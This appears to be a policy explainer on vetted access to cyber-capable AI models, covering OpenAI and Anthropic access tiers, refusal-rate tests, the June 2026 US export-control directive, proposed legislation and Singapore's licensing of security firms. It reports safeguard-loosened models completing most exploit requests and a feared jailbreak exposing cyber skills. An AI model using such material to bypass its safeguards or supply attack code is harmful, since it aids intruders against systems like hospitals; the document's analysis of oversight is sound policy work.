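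Cost is another barrier. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source software maintainers.

### How much Blue and Red unlock

When OpenAI launched Blue, it removed the external filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the refusals it had trained into the model. For Red, it trained a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse requests less often.

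OpenAI measured the difference with a set of high-risk requests, such as getting past a login check, gaining higher privileges on a computer, or combining several flaws into one attack. The figures are the share of requests that each model completed:

| Model and level | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
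| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference on requests of this kind. With the outside filters removed, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 98 per cent of them. One request was for a program that would bypass a Mac's password protection and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies, small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it.

The test does not measure how useful Blue is for investigating an attack or checking a repair, because OpenAI built the test from requests that Blue is meant to exclude. It also counts whether a model complied, not whether its exploit worked.

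OpenAI's other tests suggest that GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was only sometimes more capable. It did better on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits. On a harder test against Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol did best when each model had 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. A Blue customer who mainly looks for flaws in code could therefore have had the better tool. That advantage may not have lasted, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

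### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of users. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 partners, including Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In June it announced about 150 more, in 15 countries (CyberScoop, *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). The additions came from sectors with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and many supplied software for critical infrastructure. New partners had to meet security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

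Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. The partners that reported results found at least 129,000 verified flaws in total from April to July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this total comes from survey data from only some partners, who classified their findings differently.

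Like Ee and Kraprayoon, Anthropic thinks that repair now lags behind discovery, according to CyberScoop.

A list of 200 organisations leaves out most companies with a security team. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) set out a way to serve some of them without giving them direct access to the model. It argued that misuse is most likely when a user can prompt and steer a model directly, and much less likely when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch. Business customers could now have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code through a tool called Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with suggested repairs but could not ask Mythos for an exploit.

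### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had also been running a Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models but no access to Mythos. On 6 October 2026 it merged this with Glasswing, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The combined programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Existing Glasswing members went into the highest. The December edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers as follows:

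| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
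| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Anthropic has adjusted the process since the launch. In October it aimed to answer every application within seven business days and placed each applicant in the highest tier that the evidence supported. By December applicants chose which tier to apply for, and high demand had slowed the Red Team reviews. Anyone who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a higher one.

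For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and organisations declare that they have certain protections, such as a login step in addition to a password.

Red Team Access requires a track record. A security-testing firm needs one of these, in its own name:

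- authority to assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- recent credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue
- a recognised testing accreditation, such as one from CREST

A smaller firm that has none of them can still apply if it shows a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with qualifications in attack techniques, and a client reference or an edited test report or contract from the past 12 months. An organisation with its own red team must prove it has an established security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

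Anthropic also requires Red Team organisations to run background checks on staff and to use company-controlled devices, but the organisations themselves attest to these measures. Anthropic examines each organisation's record and largely takes its word about its employees.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. An applicant must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what work it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power station is not enough to qualify, because most of an operator's defensive work can be done with the lowest tier of access.

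In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well with Red Team settings as with the greater freedom of Specialized Access, the highest tier. It succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts with Red Team settings and, according to ETV Bharat, 67.6 per cent with no safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. Any difference between the two must lie in work that the test leaves out. For example, Help Net Security reports that Red Team settings still block tests of high-risk safety systems. In all three tiers, Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on and forbids some activities, including extortion and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic.

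The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds for refusing even honest and skilled applicants, including reputable security companies. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability to another use, and whether the law where an organisation operates could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

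### How many mistakes a check makes

Any check will admit some malicious applicants and reject some honest ones. Suppose that 10,000 people and firms apply and 50 of them are malicious. The check stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and rejects 5 per cent of the honest ones.

The vetting process stops 45 of the 50 malicious applicants and lets in the other five. It also rejects 5 per cent of the 9,950 honest applicants, or about 498, so 92 per cent of the 543 applicants it rejects are honest.

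This looks like a bad check, but it has cut the malicious share from one applicant in 200 to about one in 1,900 of those admitted. Honest people dominate the rejections because they dominate the applications. If *p* is the malicious share of applicants, *s* the share of malicious applicants that the check stops, and *f* the share of honest applicants that it wrongly rejects, then:

honest share of rejections = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]

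With *p* = 0.005, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, the result is 0.917. It gets closer to 1 as malicious applicants become rarer.

The developer can make the same check looser or stricter by asking for less or more proof. The rates in the first and last rows below are also invented:

| Check | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants rejected | Honest share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (stops 60%, wrongly rejects 1%) | 20 | about 100 | 77% |
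| Original (stops 90%, wrongly rejects 5%) | 5 | about 498 | 92% |
| Stricter (stops 98%, wrongly rejects 20%) | 1 | 1,990 | 98% |

Moving from the looser check to the original stops 15 more malicious applicants and rejects about 398 more honest ones, or roughly 27 for each malicious one stopped. The next stricter check stops only four more malicious applicants and rejects about 1,490 more honest ones, or 373 for each. It would be worthwhile only if one malicious user did more harm than turning away 373 defenders.

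How strict vetting should be depends on what the access level unlocks. In Anthropic's test, the Defense settings blocked most of the attacks, so a malicious user with that level of access would get relatively little help attacking others, and a quick check is easier to defend. The Red Team settings blocked none, which justifies asking for more proof even though this will exclude some good firms. Refusal also does less harm when the applicant can fall back on a lower level, as Anthropic allows.

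Allowing repeated applications weakens a check. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps an honest firm that sent the wrong document. But a malicious applicant with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would have a better than even chance of getting in by the seventh, if the attempts were independent. In practice, Anthropic can compare a new application with previous ones, so the attacker would need a new identity each time. A small firm's registration must be at least a year old, which makes new identities slower to produce, although a patient or well-funded attacker could register companies in advance.

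The calculation treats each applicant as one person, but an organisation may bring dozens of users. Suppose 200 honest firms each give 50 people access, and one in 1,000 of those people is dishonest. Ten dishonest people would have access, twice as many as the original check missed, and examining the firms' own records would not have found them.

### The level the testing firm would need

The invented testing firm has two tasks at the hospital. The first is to find out how the intruders got in, and Defense Access or Daybreak Blue lets its testers read records of network activity and study any malicious software left behind. The second is to find out whether someone else could get in. The firm needs Red Team Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Red from OpenAI for this task because it involves simulating an attack.

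Anthropic requires the firm to be on a suitable plan first, because the Team plan for smaller groups allows only Defense Access. If the firm lacks an accreditation, it can use the route for smaller firms. With 12 testers, it can probably find two with the right qualifications. It must also make sure that an edited report from an earlier job does not identify the client. Its 12 testers and one administrator would take up 13 of the 75 places allowed, since Anthropic counts administrators as users.

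Approval for a tier covers only work on the firm's own systems. To work for the hospital, the firm needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on managed-service requests in about a week. If it meets its targets, the firm could have Defense Access in two days and start investigating the breach about a week later. The simulated attack would have to wait at least two weeks for Red Team Access, and possibly another week if Anthropic treats penetration testing as a separate service. These delays matter because the intruders may still be in the hospital's systems.

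The firm is unlikely to need Specialized Access, since Anthropic does not list ordinary hospital networks among the systems that require it. If the hospital asked for tests of equipment that keeps patients alive, the Red Team filters might block some of those tests, and the firm would have to do them by other means.

At OpenAI, Red approval would give the firm access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and the firm could apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. It would also have to ask OpenAI whether a paid test for a client counts as internal use. If it doesn't, the firm could apply to OpenAI's partner programme, through which security companies such as NCC Group and SpecterOps use the models in their services. Business Standard reports that the models stay with the partner.

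If the hospital has its own security staff, it could also apply for Blue or Defense Access for them. Claude Security would be less useful, because it scans code the customer owns, and a hospital buys most of its software from other companies.

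## Government approval of who may use a model

In June 2026 the US government began deciding which customers could use the newest frontier models. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had made that choice themselves. Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing in an executive order on 2 June. But ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls in a way that had much the same effect as licensing.

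### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of those models. A developer that joined could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and then work with officials to choose which partners would get the model early.

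Those partners would in effect hold access licences. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and no appeal procedure. It does direct the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The hospital in the example might benefit, but it could not compel the department to help, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

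Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines before companies may sell them. Trump's final executive order rejected that approach, and nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), took this as a sign that the administration was committed to a voluntary approach.

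The disclaimer limits only that one section, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. It lists the development, publication, release and distribution of models, but not their use.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models wherever they were, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave them access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

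Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including US citizens, whom the letter did not cover. It said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The government worried that a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, might let the public use Mythos 5's cyber skills through Fable 5. Amazon had raised the concern, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

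On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter with a list of approved organisations (Annex A). Anthropic could give these organisations Mythos 5 without an export licence, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 US institutions got access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5.

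He withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 with new classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity work and, for a time, sent some routine coding to an older model. It also promised to let the government test models and safeguards before release, to share information about jailbreaks and to commit resources to joint research. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

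### How an export rule reaches employees

If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled technology to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, US export law treats the conversation as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A rule that covered only shipments would miss knowledge that the colleague could take home. The colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country counts as the destination. The rule applies only to foreign persons, a category that excludes permanent residents of the United States and refugees there.

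The letter of 12 June covered ordinary exports, transfers between or within foreign countries, and deemed exports, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Suppose that the invented testing firm is American and wants to use Mythos 5. One of its testers is a Canadian who works in its office on a visa, and another is a Canadian who works from Toronto. The two letters would have affected its people as follows:

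| Person | After 12 June | After 26 June, if the firm was on the list |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence needed, but Anthropic had disabled the model | Access |
| Canadian in the office | Licence needed | Exempt as an employee |
| Canadian in Toronto | Licence needed | Exempt as an employee |
| Foreign freelancer | Licence needed | Unclear, because the exemption covered "employees" |
| Company abroad | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless it was also on the list |

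Anthropic would have had to apply for these licences, since export law puts that duty on the exporter, but the firm would have had to tell Anthropic who its foreign users were. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider internal controls that check AI users' nationality. An employer may have that information in its personnel files, but the administrator who creates the accounts probably doesn't see it. Hiring only US citizens would not be a safe solution either, because federal law generally forbids employers to turn away permanent residents and refugees on grounds of citizenship.

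The rule might also apply to people who never log in to a model. Mayer Brown warns that, under a broad reading, a company could need a licence for foreign staff who maintain its AI systems or for foreign customers who receive a model's output remotely. A company with Canadian testers would then have to check whether they could read what an American colleague's agent had found.

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, employed Canadian developers in Canada and lost its access to Fable 5. It sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments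 on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the argument.

Several points support this view. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department lacks that power now. The law also defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item. Mayer Brown adds that a rule of January 2025 had controlled model weights. A customer who sends Fable a question does not receive the weights.

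Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item. Private letters of this kind are fairly common, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department has sent them to American semiconductor exporters, usually about particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreign national was new.

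### Whether the danger justified the directive

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models could be used by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Washington Examiner also reported concern that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. One of them told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

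This is again the argument for a head start, with the government as the defender. It also explains the speed, because a government that waits for a full investigation may act too late if attackers can already use a jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that the danger was small. It said the demonstration it reviewed had used the technique to find a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, the directive kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and the government has not published its evidence. The outcome does not settle the matter either. Anthropic tightened its filters, which suggests they had room for improvement. But the government accepted the result within three weeks, suggesting it could have asked for better filters in the first place.

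Nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. Under the directive, an American ransomware criminal could use Fable 5, but a Canadian who repaired hospital networks could not. A foreign intelligence service could also use an account stolen from an American. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (Associated Press, *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Other agencies might have raised the same objection beforehand, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

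Transformer argues that governments should oversee dangerous models, but calls this "the worst version" of a licensing regime. It objects that officials had no agreed threshold for danger and acted only after customers had begun to rely on the model. It also doubts their motives, because the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

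In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries about secret power over who gets a model first. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner offers no evidence that officials have done anything like this, but the public could not easily find out if they had.

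### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed the government was not singling out Anthropic.

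A request is harder to challenge in court than a directive. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, so there was no official decision for a judge to overturn, and a customer left off the list could complain only to OpenAI. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since OpenAI had watched its main rival lose two products overnight, but OpenAI also works closely with the government and may have had other reasons to agree.

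The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators have written to ask what it contains. Keeping the cyber tests secret is defensible, because publishing them could show attackers what a model can do and developers how to score below the threshold. The case for keeping the conditions for becoming a trusted partner secret is much weaker. Without seeing them, the testing firm can't tell whether it needs an accreditation, American owners or a list of hospital clients.

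The government has kept a part in approving users through its joint reviews with Anthropic of applicants for Specialized Access.

### What a lawful approval system would need

Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in a statute. Congress could write such a statute and include a requirement that the government approve individual users. The Constitution would limit how officials used the power.

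Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship law because it lacked three safeguards: the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the ruling must be brief, and the ruling must come promptly. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court rejected an ordinance that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks.

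Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Two years later another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but found that the ban targeted what the program did. A restriction on writing exploits resembles the DVD ban. The removal of Fable 5 would be harder to defend on that ground, because it also stopped people from using the model to read, write and argue about every other subject.

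The Fifth Amendment requires "due process" before the government takes away a person's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, whether better procedures would prevent it, and how much those procedures would burden the government. A firm that already holds a licence has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant, because courts are more likely to protect something a firm is already entitled to than something it hopes to get. Lutnick's right to change his list at any time would make it hard for an approved firm to show that it had such an entitlement. Foreign nationals outside the United States have few constitutional rights, so Legion was better placed to sue than its developers in Canada.

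Export law makes a challenge even harder, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, as Legion did, but it cannot rely on the usual argument that a decision was unreasonable on the evidence.

A workable statute would therefore specify which capabilities require approval and what an applicant must prove. It would set the agency a deadline, because a late approval uses up the testing firm's head start. A firm that was refused would get written reasons and could appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. A judge could see all of any classified evidence, while the firm could see only a summary. In an emergency, officials could suspend access immediately but would have to hold a hearing within days.

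Some of this needs no new law. Mayer Brown points out that the department could publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of its control list, so every developer would know which models concern the government.

### Who could stop access under the bills in Congress

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any such model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

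Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of several ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by giving "not publicly available" help with a cyber weapon. That last condition would have mattered in June, because Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same flaws would have become a legal question, with evidence on both sides.

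| | Directive of 12 June | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| Test | Risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the model | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Length | Until the department changes or withdraws it | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable |
| Evidence | Not shown in detail to Anthropic | Disclosed to the developer at a hearing |
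| Publication | None | Final orders, with redactions |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

Suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The government would bear the burden of proof at the hearing. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The final order could last until mid-July, and renewing it would require fresh findings.

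The weak point is the first 45 days, when the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary appoints, would review the Secretary's own order. Until a final order followed, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so under this timetable they could have ended before any judge reviewed the evidence.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) presents the emergency power as the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would bind the president too. But Lutnick's stated reason in June was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same risk and claim that the bill's limits did not apply. To challenge that claim, the developer would have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial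 part of the real reason.

The bill also does little for users, because only the developer can request the hearing. If the Secretary let a short list of customers keep using a model, the testing firm and the hospital would have no right under the bill to argue that they belonged on it.

Others think the emergency power would come too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI developers, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order such corrections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The same article describes a broader plan by Pramila Jayapal, another House Democrat. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion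 or more would also need Congress's approval. Government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Her plan would license developers, which is much closer to what Altman asked for in 2023 than to a system for approving users.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. In September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a full House vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One change would let states keep AI laws stricter than the federal one, whereas the July version would have overridden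 many of them. She had still not released the full text at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

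## Licensing the trade or the person through a professional body

A professional body judges whether someone is fit to do a kind of work, whichever tools they use, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government each decide who may use a particular model. If developers accepted the body's judgement, the hypothetical testing firm could prove its competence once instead of applying separately to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic already partly does this by counting accreditation from a body such as CREST towards Red Team Access.

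A professional licence can belong to a person or to a firm. The two AI proposals described below would license individuals, and neither is law. Singapore and the UK already approve security-testing firms through schemes run by government agencies, although the UK also relies on titles from a professional body.

### An AI driver's licence

The proposal for an "AI driver's licence" dates from when GPT-4o was among the strongest models. Anyone who wanted to use an advanced AI system would first have to take a course and pass an exam. Companies offering these systems would have to check that their customers held the licence. Users and companies that broke these rules would face penalties. Nobody would need a licence to develop a model.

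An international body such as the ISO, which sets technical standards, would write the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit both the issuers and the companies that offer AI.

The course would cover the ethics and safety of AI and take 5 to 12 hours, including the exam. The proposal's supporters want a low price, a single class of licence and no background checks. They considered Swiss gun licences, which require background checks, but thought checks on AI users would cost too much and delay the scheme.

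Supporters hope to reduce both deliberate misuse and accidents within organisations, but the course is better suited to preventing accidents. It might teach a tester to limit where an agent can go, but a criminal could pass the ethics exam and still misuse a model. Supporters also expect the cheapest and most convenient licences to be the most successful, which would give issuers a reason to make the exam easy.

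Another problem is the definition of an advanced system. The supporters would use the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act, which depends mainly on what a system is for. The Act lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, but not penetration testing. At the testing firm, an office manager who used AI to sort CVs might need a licence, while a tester who used a model to break into a hospital's network might not.

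The licence would normally last for life, though the supporters accept that rapid changes in AI might justify an expiry date. They leave the penalties to later work and do not say how a licence would be withdrawn. A workable version would need a shared register of cancelled licences, so that a user banned for misuse could not move to another AI company.

### Making AI engineering a profession

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the people who build AI instead of those who use it. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, blames much of the harm from AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers built hundreds of AI tools to help diagnose and treat patients, some of which they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. A review of 62 tools found none fit for clinical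 use.

Under Sharma's plan, engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and show that they were competent. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include compulsory teaching on AI's risks, since few now require courses in safety, security or ethics.

A board of engineers and members of the public would decide which tasks required a licence. Training a model would require a licence, and configuring one probably would, but Sharma leaves open whether collecting the training data or testing the model should. Academic researchers and open-source communities would be exempt because they do not sell to the public. The exemption could cover a volunteer who removed the safeguards from a published model and shared the result.

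The licence would also create a duty of care. Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the profession's standard of care. American courts generally refuse to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because the field has no licensing law or binding code of ethics. If AI engineers were licensed, a patient harmed by a badly tested diagnostic tool could sue the engineer who built it for malpractice. Sharma would have engineers document their decisions, which would help the patient show where the mistake occurred. Sharma also expects engineers to buy insurance that could pay the damages.

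Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board. Sharma bases this process on the system for disciplining doctors, in which a board investigates complaints, holds hearings in some cases and allows appeals. Its penalties range from censure and extra training to loss of the licence.

Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that AI engineering is ready for a professional standard, because the field is young and experts disagree about good practice. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he prefers strict liability for now, which would make a defendant pay for harm even if nobody had been careless. Courts could later adopt a malpractice standard for decisions that depend on professional judgement. Sharma replies that a licensing system would force the field to develop the missing standards. That may be true eventually, but until then the board would have to discipline engineers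 without agreed rules. The security expert Bruce Schneier was also unsure that licensing was feasible in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024).

### Singapore's licence for security firms

Since 2022, Singapore has licensed companies that sell penetration testing or managed security monitoring (watching a client's network for signs of attack). The government started with these two services because their providers can gain extensive access to clients' systems and sensitive information, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022).

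If the hospital were in Singapore, the testing firm would need a licence to simulate an attack but not to investigate the breach. The official text on Singapore Statutes Online defines forensic examination as a cybersecurity service, but not as one of the two that require a licence. Scanning a network for flaws without exploiting them needs no licence either. AI agents could make this distinction hard to apply, because an agent sent only to scan a network might also exploit the flaws it found, which would be a penetration test.

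The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* applies to businesses that sell these services to others. An employee who works for a licensed firm does not need a separate licence, as the Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office confirms. The following are also exempt:

- staff who test their own employer's systems
- a company that provides the service to a related company for that company's own benefit
- a company that sells security software for customers to install without its help

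Freelancers, subcontractors, resellers and foreign companies serving the Singapore market need licences. Some businesses asked for a single licence to cover a whole corporate group. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore refused, partly because clients may not know which company in the group is doing the work.

The exemption for software may become more important as AI improves. If a hospital installs an automated testing tool and runs it without help, the seller needs no licence, even if the tool does the work of a licensed firm.

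The agency can refuse a licence if a firm or any of its officers is not "fit and proper". Officers are directors, partners and others responsible for managing the business. The agency may consider convictions for fraud or dishonesty, civil judgments, insolvency and any licence it has revoked. It may also consider an officer's mental health, but it says a properly managed condition, certified by a health professional, will not affect eligibility. It can also refuse an application on national security grounds.

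None of these criteria measures a tester's skill. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore set no quality requirements at first because it wanted a light-touch system. Its *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework*, published in February 2026, gave firms until 31 December to obtain a Cyber Trust mark or an equivalent certificate. The mark shows that a firm protects its own systems and data, so it is still weak evidence of how well the firm tests other organisations' systems.

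For each job, a firm must record the client's name and address, who did the work, the date and the type of service, and keep the records for at least three years after the job ends. Companies that monitor networks around the clock said they would struggle to list every employee on every shift, and the agency said that documents such as contracts could be enough. The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* does not specifically require a log of AI models or agents' actions, but the government could add that requirement through regulations.

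Since October 2025 officials have also had the power to enter a licensed firm's premises and inspect its records. The main penalties, in Singapore dollars, are:

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Selling or advertising a licensable service without a licence | $50,000 fine, two years in prison, or both |
| Giving false information in an application, or knowingly supplying false records | $10,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
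| Failing to cooperate with an inspection without a reasonable excuse | $10,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Breaking a licence condition | $10,000 for each breach, up to $50,000 in total |

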